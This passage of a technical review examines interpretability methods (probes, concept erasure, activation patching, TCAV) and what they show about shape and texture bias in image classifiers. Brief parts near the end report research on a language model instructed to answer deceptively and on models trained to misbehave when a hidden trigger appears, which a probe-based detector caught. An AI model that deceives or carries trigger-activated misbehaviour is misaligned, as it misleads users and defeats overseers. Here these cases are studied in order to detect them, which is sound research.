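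They did this for a standard AlexNet and for AlexNet-R, which had been trained on photographs altered slightly to cause errors. Of the answers that matched either cue, 17.0% matched shape for the standard network and 81.6% did for AlexNet-R. Other copies of AlexNet have had a shape bias of 28% to 43%. AlexNet-R was much less accurate on ImageNet, at 39.8% compared with 56.5% for the standard network.

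The researchers used Network Dissection to label the channels. This method compares each channel's map with outlines that people have drawn around about 1,400 concepts in images, and names the channel after the concept its map overlaps best. In the standard AlexNet, channels named after textures had an average Texture score almost twice their average Shape score. In AlexNet-R, the two averages were about equal. The table shows some individual channels.

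| Network and layer | Channel | Best-matching concept | Shape score | Texture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv4 | 19 | spiralled | 18 | 22 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 5 | red | 5 | 10 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 187 | spiralled | 9 | 4 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | 221 | cobwebbed | 3 | 17 |
| AlexNet-R, conv4 | 92 | white | 8 | 14 |
| AlexNet-R, conv5 | 110 | banded | 17 | 19 |

Channel 19 responds to circular patterns such as wheels and clocks. Without it, AlexNet no longer recognised some clocks and cars by their shape, or some reddish-pink cars and birds by their texture. All six channels affected both shape and texture answers. Agarwal and colleagues report averages and examples like these, but do not count how many channels mattered for both.

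The raw scores are hard to compare because each network gave more answers of one kind, so more of that kind could change. The standard AlexNet gave 4.9 texture answers for every shape answer (83.0 / 17.0). If removing a texture channel changed only twice as many texture answers as shape answers, each shape answer was about 2.4 times as likely to change as a texture answer. In AlexNet-R, texture answers were rarer, and each was about 4.4 times as likely to change as a shape answer. In both networks, answers that went against the usual preference were more likely to change, perhaps because the weaker cue had decided them by a small margin.

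The results suggest that contours influence AlexNet's answers, at least on the images it classifies by shape. But each of these channels carries information about both shape and texture, so removing one never changes shape alone. The Shape score also ignores the images that AlexNet classified by texture, which are the ones in dispute. Removing channels one at a time can miss a channel's influence if other channels compensate for its loss. Islam and colleagues removed hundreds of units together, but they measured the effect on a trained segmentation readout instead of on the classifier.

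### Keeping only the strongest activations

In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) removed most of the activity in a layer at once. They kept the K% of values in each channel with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. With K = 10%, a 13 by 13 map keeps about 17 of its 169 values.

This raised the shape bias of an ordinary AlexNet and VGG-16 without retraining. With K at 10% or 20%, the two networks matched or exceeded the vision transformers in the comparison. The increase varied widely among the 16 classes, and Li and colleagues plot it without giving exact figures.

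The head's weights did not change, so the surviving activations must have contained shape information that it could already use. That fits the idea that texture normally outweighs shape. However, random guessing gives a shape bias of 50%, so some of the increase could come from damage to the networks.

The researchers think that strong activations encode the structure of objects and weak ones encode texture. To test this, they used VGG-16 to synthesise images whose Gram matrices matched those of a photograph. When they left out the strongest activations, the images lost much of the photograph's structure. But the texture in a cue-conflict image covers the whole picture, while the object's contours occupy few positions. Removing 80% or 90% of the positions may therefore weaken texture simply because its evidence is more spread out.

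They also trained ResNet-18 networks from the start with a layer that kept 20% of the activations, using two sets of ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy on stylised images rose from 49.3% to 55.4% on the first set and from 52.4% to 59.7% on the second, and accuracy on ordinary photographs rose by about two points. Another version replaced the surviving values in each channel with their average, so that only their positions differed. Its accuracy on stylised images was 56.8% on the first set, which matches the full benefit, but 53.1% on the second, which is almost no improvement.

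*Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) targets texture more directly. Its method is more likely to set an activation to zero when the image patch beneath it resembles its surroundings, as patches of fur or plain colour do. Because the method is used to train networks, it can't show how much a standard network that has already been trained relies on texture.

### Erasing a property that a probe can find

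Concept erasure begins with labels for the property that a researcher wants to remove. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used it to find out which grammatical properties a language model needs to predict words:

1. Record the model's activations at one layer and train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that the probe uses. If the probe has a single direction ŵ of length 1, the new vector is h′ = h − (ŵ · h)ŵ.
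3. Train another probe on the new vectors, since other directions may still reveal the property, and remove its directions too. Continue until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always giving the most common answer.
4. Pass the resulting vectors through the rest of the unchanged model and compare its predictions with the original ones.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions from the original vectors and measure the effect again.

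The first three steps are called iterative null-space projection. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a probe's null space as the set of activations for which the probe always makes the same prediction. The rationale for the method, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes it, is that a linear output layer cannot respond to a property that no linear classifier can recover.

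The model was BERT, which predicted the right word about 94% of the time before any removal. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
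| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could identify the start and end of a phrase fairly well, but erasing this information did not hurt performance. Erasing the coarse part of speech lowered performance by 32 points, far more than random removal did. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the effect of erasure, although six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well.

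The result for phrases applies only to the last layer and to runs in which BERT's input included the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for random removal. Erasing phrase boundaries from some of the middle layers lowered accuracy more. A property can thus have no effect at the last layer because the model has already used it in earlier layers.

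The random control is least helpful when erasure removes nearly everything. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions for grammatical relations leaves very little. When the word was hidden, the procedure removed 820 directions, so some must have been redundant. Accuracy fell to 4.7% whether the chosen directions or random ones were removed.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the tests and compared two gentler methods. Mean projection calculates the difference between each class's average vector and the average of all the other vectors. It then removes these directions, at most one per class, in a single step. LEACE also removes few directions, and *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) notes that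 it provably prevents every linear classifier from predicting the property.

In the repeated tests, random removal did more damage than iterative projection for two of the three properties, so those two results were not evidence that BERT used the properties. The gentler methods passed this control every time. For grammatical relations, word accuracy was 8.7% after iterative projection, 79.5% after mean projection and 86.8% after LEACE, so the estimated loss from erasing the same property ranged from 85 points to 7 across methods.

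### Side effects of erasure

A linear probe uses anything that helps to predict its label, so erasing the direction it finds can also remove correlated features. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) aimed to remove an image classifier's direction for mannequin heads, which often appear in photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl). In layer 4, that direction also seemed to capture the stole itself, while in layer 10 it captured the mannequin head almost exclusively. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) tries to limit such harm by suppressing a direction only when a chosen condition holds.

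*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* found contours in the texture cue of cue-conflict images, so an attempt to erase the texture class might also remove some shape.

The standard controls address only some of these problems. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) points out that random removal controls for the number of dimensions removed, but not for how much the activations vary along them. Random directions usually carry only a small part of the variation, while the directions that separate classes may carry much more. For the gentler methods, which removed between 12 and 45 of BERT's 768 dimensions, random removal barely changed the predictions, so this test is easy to pass. A stricter control would remove directions that carry as much variation but are unrelated to the property.

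Elazar and colleagues used a second control: they supplied the correct label for the erased property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues supplied grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.1% after iterative projection and to 96.8% after mean projection. The 96.8% exceeds the original 94.1%, but retraining with the label improves accuracy by three or four points even when nothing has been erased. The retrained layer may also use the label in a way that the original layer did not.

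Erasure can also be incomplete. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Linear erasure leaves nonlinear traces, which later layers can turn back into a form that a linear probe can decode. AlexNet has two layers with ReLU between pool3 and the class scores, and these could recover erased shape information in the same way.

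Altered activations may also be unlike any that the network normally produces. ResNet-50's pooled features are never negative, because they are averages of ReLU outputs, but projection can make them negative. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the unfamiliar values rather than the missing property. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) raises this concern about masking parts of a picture. It therefore also removes concepts inside a layer of an image classifier and compares the loss of accuracy with the loss from random directions. That comparison helps only if the random change is about as unnatural as removing the concept.

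An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the network may normally use the altered feature but have another cue that is sufficient without it. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) describes a simple model of the early visual cortex that distinguishes faces from other objects. When the filters its classifier relied on most were removed, accuracy fell only slightly, because the remaining filters largely made up for them.

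### Swapping activations between images

Activation patching avoids artificial values by copying activations from another image. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used it alongside linear probes on a vision transformer that counts objects. The images contained between one and ten black squares and rectangles, and the network counted them without error. Each of its 12 layers holds one vector, called a token, for every patch of the image. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the others and supplies the answer.

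In a typical test, one image contained objects A and B and the other only A. The researchers copied a token from one image into the same layer and position of the other, then let the network finish:

- Copying B's token into the image without B changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers.
- Copying A's token changed the answer in the middle layers, although both images contained A. The answer moved towards the count in the image that supplied the token.
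- Copying the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The linear probes, trained to predict the count from a single token, gave very different results from copying. In the middle layers, copying object tokens could change the answer, but a probe recovered the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe recovered the count from them more than 90% of the time, but copying them had no effect. For the CLS token, probe accuracy passed 90% by the middle layers, well before copying the token affected the answer. Huang and Chang found the same pattern in 20 pairs of images.

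They suggest, as a preliminary explanation, that the network is still moving information between tokens in the middle layers. It reads from the object tokens and keeps updating the CLS token, so it would soon overwrite whatever a researcher copies into CLS.

Part of the result for the final layers follows from the network's design. After tokens exchange information for the last time, an object token cannot affect the answer, whatever it contains. The lack of an effect is more informative in the layers just before that last exchange.

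A less surprising explanation for the strong effect of weakly decodable tokens is that the probe had to give the exact count out of ten, while a rough signal of "more than one" is enough to change an answer from 1 to 2. In other tests that support this explanation, copying a rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle changed the answer to 2, never to 3. Copying also replaces everything in the token, so the method shows which tokens matter at each layer, but not that the count inside them caused the change.

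### The missing experiment on shape

No published study appears to have erased shape or texture from an ImageNet classifier's activations and then measured its answers. Jiang and colleagues write that shape may remain encoded without determining the output, but the studies they cite are by Hermann and colleagues and Islam and colleagues, who trained new readouts.

The most direct version would use ResNet-50's 2,048 pooled features, because only a linear head follows them:

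1. Divide the object photographs and textures into two groups, and use only the first group to find the directions for shape.
2. Calculate the average features for each of the 16 shape classes. The differences between 16 averages span at most 15 directions. Remove these from the features of every image.
3. Using the second group, check that a new shape probe scores close to 6.25% and that a texture probe is as accurate as before.
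4. Run the original head on the altered features and count shape, texture and other answers separately. Include outline drawings and ordinary photographs as well as conflict images.
5. Repeat the test with the directions for texture, and with unrelated directions that carry as much variation.

After step 2, all 16 shape classes have the same average features in the first group. Because the head is linear, each class score also has the same average for every shape class.

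If the head gives shape no weight, erasing shape should not change the network's answers on any kind of image. If texture usually outweighs shape, erasing shape should lower the 15.7% shape match and the number of outline drawings the network recognises, but leave most texture answers the same. If the cues are redundant, the network should still recognise ordinary photographs after either cue is erased, but not after both are.

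A further test would replace the shape information instead of erasing it, for example by giving a cat-shaped elephant the average shape component of a knife. Truong credits earlier work on language models for the principle that an intervention should change the output in a predicted direction. If the head uses shape, its scores for knives should rise, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

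Step 3 is probably the hardest to meet. Late in the network, a single direction may represent "elephant" whether the evidence is the outline of a trunk or a patch of grey skin. The shape averages would then vary along the same directions as the texture averages, so erasing one cue would erase the other. In that case, the pooled features would have no separate shape signal that the head could leave unused.

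## What a probe can show about the use of a concept

Nobody appears to have erased shape from an ImageNet classifier and checked whether its answers changed, so probes remain the main evidence about shape inside these networks. Inferring that a network uses shape because a probe finds shape in one of its layers conflates four claims, and the probe's accuracy is direct evidence only for the first.

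| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence for shape in ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| The layer carries information about shape | A probe that succeeds on new object photographs | 66.2%, probably with mostly familiar photographs |
| Training made shape easier to read | The same probe on an untrained copy | Silhouette score of 48.0 before training, 70.6 after; no baseline for the shape class |
| The output depends on shape | A change in shape and nothing else | Shape match of 15.7%, against at most 3.7% if only texture mattered |
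| The network goes by shape when cues disagree | Images with conflicting cues | 15.7% shape answers, 44.9% texture answers |

The silhouette scores come from Islam and colleagues and the other results from Hermann and colleagues. The 3.7% follows from the design of the conflict images, in which each texture class appears equally often with each of the 15 other shapes. If the answers depended only on texture, the 55.1% of answers that missed the texture class could match the shape at most one time in 15, which is 3.7% of all answers (55.1 / 15). The real figure is four times higher, so something from the object photograph affects the answers, though not necessarily the whole outline.

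The fourth claim implies the third, because a network can't use shape to decide its answers unless shape affects its output. The third implies the first, because shape can't affect the output through a layer that has no information about it. The reverse implications don't hold. The claim about training is separate from the third and fourth, because training can make a property easier to decode without making the output depend on it, and a network can use a property that its untrained copy already passed on from the input.

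### Properties that cannot help with the task

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe's success implies that a property was useful to the network. They trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Some networks were trained only on the 69,652 pairs, out of 392,702, in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Others were trained on the same number of pairs from the full collection, in which tense varied. They then froze the networks and trained a probe with one hidden layer to tell past from present in new sentences. They did the same for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was.

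| Property | Guessing | Probe, property varied in training | Probe, property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 50% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Subject singular or plural | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Object singular or plural | 50% | 76.1% | 75.5% |

These figures are for one of four architectures. In the others, the two kinds of network also stayed within three points of each other.

Much of the information came from word vectors already trained on other text. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in networks trained on the full collection. Probing a network that starts from pretrained vectors therefore partly measures the effect of that earlier training.

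When a property is constant in the training data, training does not push a network to use it or to ignore it. Tense might therefore still affect the answers if it varied later. The sorting was also imperfect, since the automatic labels for tense agreed with the standard ones only 89% of the time.

An artificial task provides a stricter test. Each pair consisted of two strings of the letters a and b, and the second string "followed" from the first if both began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The network classified every evaluation pair correctly, so the c cannot have changed any of those answers. A probe still detected the c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for always giving the more common answer. Smaller networks retained less information about the c, which suggests that spare capacity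 is part of the reason networks retain it.

### How much the probe learns by itself

A probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector reflecting its sentence. In their control task, every word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. They define

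selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The hidden layer barely improves accuracy on the real task but lets the probe memorise far more. The last two rows also show that comparing accuracy with an untrained baseline can hide what training added about grammar. The probe is hardly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained one, but individual words are easier to identify from the untrained layer, so the probe there may owe more of its score to memorising words. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the trained layer has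 to rely more on properties that emerged in training.

For the shape probes, the matching control would assign each of the 160 object photographs a random class and keep that class across all its textures. The size of the splits suggests that three quarters of the held-out images showed photographs the probe had already seen in training. If so, a probe that memorised those photographs perfectly and guessed the rest would score 75% + 25% × 1/16 = 76.6%. ResNet-50's shape probe scored 66.2% and AlexNet's 77.9%. Allowing for sampling error, a probe that could only recognise individual photographs might have produced either result.

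*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the way control tasks are built. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the task becomes a rather trivial memory exercise that does not resemble language. This objection has less force for the shape probes, because an object photograph has a single class in the real task too.

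High selectivity would strengthen the claim that a layer carries information about shape. It would say nothing about whether the output depends on it.

### When the probe finds something else

Even a probe that generalises to new examples may detect only a correlate of the concept. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *ICON decomposition* with a VGG-16 that classified skin lesions. They pasted a microscope lens into some of the test images. The training images contained no such lens, so the network could not have learned to treat it as a sign of melanoma.

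The researchers then increased the share of melanoma images that contained the lens, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. They expressed the probe score for each of 18 concepts as a percentage of the total, so the average was 5.6%. The lens's share rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, although the network did not change. When melanoma and the lens usually occur together, a probe for the lens can easily rely on the information a network uses to detect melanoma instead.

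Their own method measures how much of a layer's variance each concept and the diagnosis explain when all are considered together. Where concepts overlap, it assigns the shared variance to the strongest. The lens accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance in the last two layers of this network. In networks trained with the lens as a shortcut, its share of the explained variance in the class scores rose to 43% as the networks came to rely on it. In earlier layers, a small share would be weaker evidence that a network does not use a concept, since Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature explaining only about 5% of a layer's variance could fully determine an answer.

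Texture hardly predicts the shape class in the cue-conflict images, but a probe for "bicycle shape" could still rely on small curved contours rather than on how the parts fit together.

A further test of a probe is to change the images and run it again. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes two standards. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples like those it was trained on. It is strongly decodable if the probe, without retraining, also gives the right values after a deliberate change to the input. If the target object was always a red mug, a probe for the target's position might meet the first standard by locating the red mug, but it would then fail the second when the target changed.

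A researcher could test a shape probe on outline drawings and on finely shuffled images, which keep only short stretches of contour. High accuracy on the shuffled images would mean that the probe relied on local contours, but low accuracy would be harder to interpret because the probe was not trained on anything like them. Visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same pieces in different arrangements, would be a fairer test, because a probe that ignored the arrangement could not tell the two pictures apart.

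### Concept activation vectors

Probing stops at the layer it examines. Kim and colleagues added a measure of how the rest of the network responds to the direction a probe finds. Their method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), appeared in a paper on explaining classifiers through concepts that people understand; Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe these steps:

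1. Collect images that show a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random images.
2. Train a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations h at one layer. The concept activation vector v has length 1, is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the concept.
3. For each image of a class k, such as zebra, calculate how fast the class score z_k changes as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative S = ∇z_k(h) · v.
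4. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive.
5. Repeat with different random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the scores do not differ significantly from 0.5.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on a case where the answer was roughly known. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each image. The captions were always right for one network and increasingly unreliable for the others. The researchers then measured each network's accuracy on images without captions to see which cue it relied on. The networks still recognised cabs well, and the TCAV score for the picture was high. For cucumbers, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were higher in networks trained with less reliable captions. However, accuracy without captions measures whether the picture is enough by itself,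 not which cue the network follows when the picture and caption disagree.

In the two-number classifier, shape gets the maximum TCAV score even though texture decides the answer whenever the two conflict. The classifier's elephant score minus its cat score is 4t + s, where t is texture and s is shape. The concept vector for elephant shape is (0, 1), and the derivative along it is 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 for every image, so the TCAV score for shape is 1. Texture also gets a score of 1, and shape would still get 1 if the classifier computed 100t + s.

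The same thing happens wherever a linear head directly follows the layer. For ResNet-50's pooled features, the gradient of a class score is that class's row of weights, which is the same for every image. With any single concept vector, either every image has a positive derivative or none does, so the TCAV score must be 1 or 0. The score cannot distinguish a strong influence from a weak one. *α-TCAV* (2026) criticises this all-or-nothing counting as overconfident, and Kim and colleagues themselves note that one could use the size of the derivative instead of its sign.

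The sizes of the toy classifier's derivatives, 4 for texture and 1 for shape, are informative, but they depend on how strongly the layer represents each cue. If the layer stored texture as T = 10t, the same classifier would compute 0.4T + s, and the derivatives would be 0.4 for texture and 1 for shape. Shape would then seem more important, although every answer would stay the same. A fair comparison multiplies each derivative by how much the cue, as stored in the layer, varies.

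Relative TCAV, a variant that trains the probe to separate two concepts from each other instead of from random images, works better here. Suppose one set of images has only elephant shape (t = 0, s = 1) and the other has only elephant texture (t = 1, s = 0). The direction from texture to shape is (−1, 1)/√2, and the derivative along it is (−4 + 1)/√2 = −2.1. Replacing texture with shape lowers the elephant score, which correctly shows that texture is the stronger cue.

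TCAV has the same problem with correlated features. In ordinary photographs shape and texture agree, so a probe trained on them to find "elephant shape" would have the vector (1, 1)/√2. A classifier that computes 4t ignores shape, but its derivative along that vector is 2.8, so TCAV gives "shape" the maximum score. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes this entanglement of concepts as a general weakness of the method. It also says that concept vectors can be inconsistent between layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the image.

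*Adversarial TCAV* (2020) applied a related method to shape and texture and hypothesised that the layer it studied was less sensitive to textures such as cat fur than to shapes such as fins and tails. But it calculated sensitivity by multiplying the concept vector by an image's activations. Like a probe, this measures how strongly the layer represents the concept, not how the class score responds to it.

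A nonzero derivative of ResNet-50's output along a clean shape direction would support the claim that the output depends on shape, which probe accuracy cannot do, however high. The derivative would not show that shape outweighs texture, or even that shape ever changes the top answer.

### Which parts of a probe's direction affect the answer

A probe's direction is usually a mixture, and only some of its ingredients may affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, separated the ingredients with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

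h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength for the current input. Most strengths are zero.

The researchers instructed a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true. At layer 20, a known probe direction w separated true from false statements almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98). They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by the size of w · d, the weight the probe gives the feature, and separately by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12 members, although chance would give fewer than one.

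They then removed features from the activations and counted how often the model's answer switched. The table shows the results for sets of 16 features.

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Important to the probe, taking activity into account | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings ("shared") | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest probe weight | 6.1% | 0.16 |
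| Highest response of the model | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

In the main experiment, removing 54 shared features changed 27% of the answers, while removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the removals had not simply broken it.

The gap was smaller in a stricter test, in which the researchers ranked the features on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%. The experiment also covers only one model, one layer and one main task.

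The first row of the table limits what the results imply about probing. The researchers selected those 16 features using only the probe and the activations, not the model's answers, and this set had the largest effect. A feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activation times its weight, f × (w · d), so a feature with a large weight contributes little if it is rarely active, and judging features by weight alone was a mistake. Removing the whole probe direction also changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the output, though most answers stayed the same.

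A feature's effect on the answers doesn't prove that it means what its label suggests. When the researchers removed 16 shared features, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features evidently push the model towards the answer "True", but this doesn't show that they represent truth.

A probe can also decode information from one part of a model when the effective place to intervene is another part. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines two models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, with separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Removing one direction in the generation pathway hurt text-only spatial reasoning more than symbolic reasoning, by 16.8 points in BAGEL and 8.0 in Janus-Pro. Probes could also decode spatial information from the understanding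 pathway, but the researchers found no direction or set of directions there whose removal hurt spatial reasoning selectively; removal caused general damage instead. The models may still use that information in a form too entangled with other information to remove on its own.

### What probes are good for

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept these criticisms but still recommend probes for several purposes. The simplest is to find out whether a network's activations contain a piece of information at all. For example, someone checking whether the activations reveal private details about a person has to consider any way of reading those details out, not only the network's own.

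A probe can also serve as a detector. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. A linear detector, built from contrasting answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. The detector only needed a direction that reliably indicated the misbehaviour, whether or not the model's output depended on that direction.

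A probe on an image classifier shows how well a new head might perform. Last-layer retraining relies on this, since the new head that Kirichenko and colleagues fitted for the Waterbirds images was a linear probe trained to classify the bird. But the probe's result applies only to the images and labels used to train it, so the shape probes do not predict how well a 1,000-class head would classify photographs.

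Probes can also guide interventions by offering candidate directions to a researcher who wants to change how a network represents shape. Amnesic probing removes those directions. Barez and colleagues describe a finer test, which takes the part of one input's activations that lies along the probe's directions, copies it into the activations for another input, and leaves the rest alone. If the output then moves towards the property of the first input, those directions carry something the network uses. Probe-based selection succeeded in the experiment on Gemma, which suggests that probes are a reasonable way to choose where to intervene, but they can miss important places. In the counting transformer that Huang and Chang studied, copying object tokens in the middle layers changed the answers even though a probe could barely read the count from those tokens.

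Failed probes are informative within limits. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, while Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) limits what a failure shows to the particular instrument and population tested. Sion used a probe to test whether a language model represented a path it had not chosen. The probe scored 52.1%, not significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, although it had passed checks that it could detect other signals. Sion does not conclude that the model lacked such representations.

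A probe can fail to detect information that a network still contains. Ravichander and colleagues trained their string-comparing network so that a classifier trained alongside it would fail to detect the irrelevant letter c. At one setting, that classifier's accuracy fell to 47.8%, no better than guessing, but a new probe trained on the finished network detected the letter 95.3% of the time.

If a linear probe fails to decode shape from a layer, how much that shows depends on what follows the layer. In ResNet-50, only a linear classifier follows the pooled features. If a linear probe with ample training data could not recover the shape class from those features on new photographs, no other linear head would be likely to classify such images by shape, and earlier layers would have to change. The same failure at AlexNet's pool3 would show less, because the nonlinear layers after it could extract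 shape information that a linear probe cannot.
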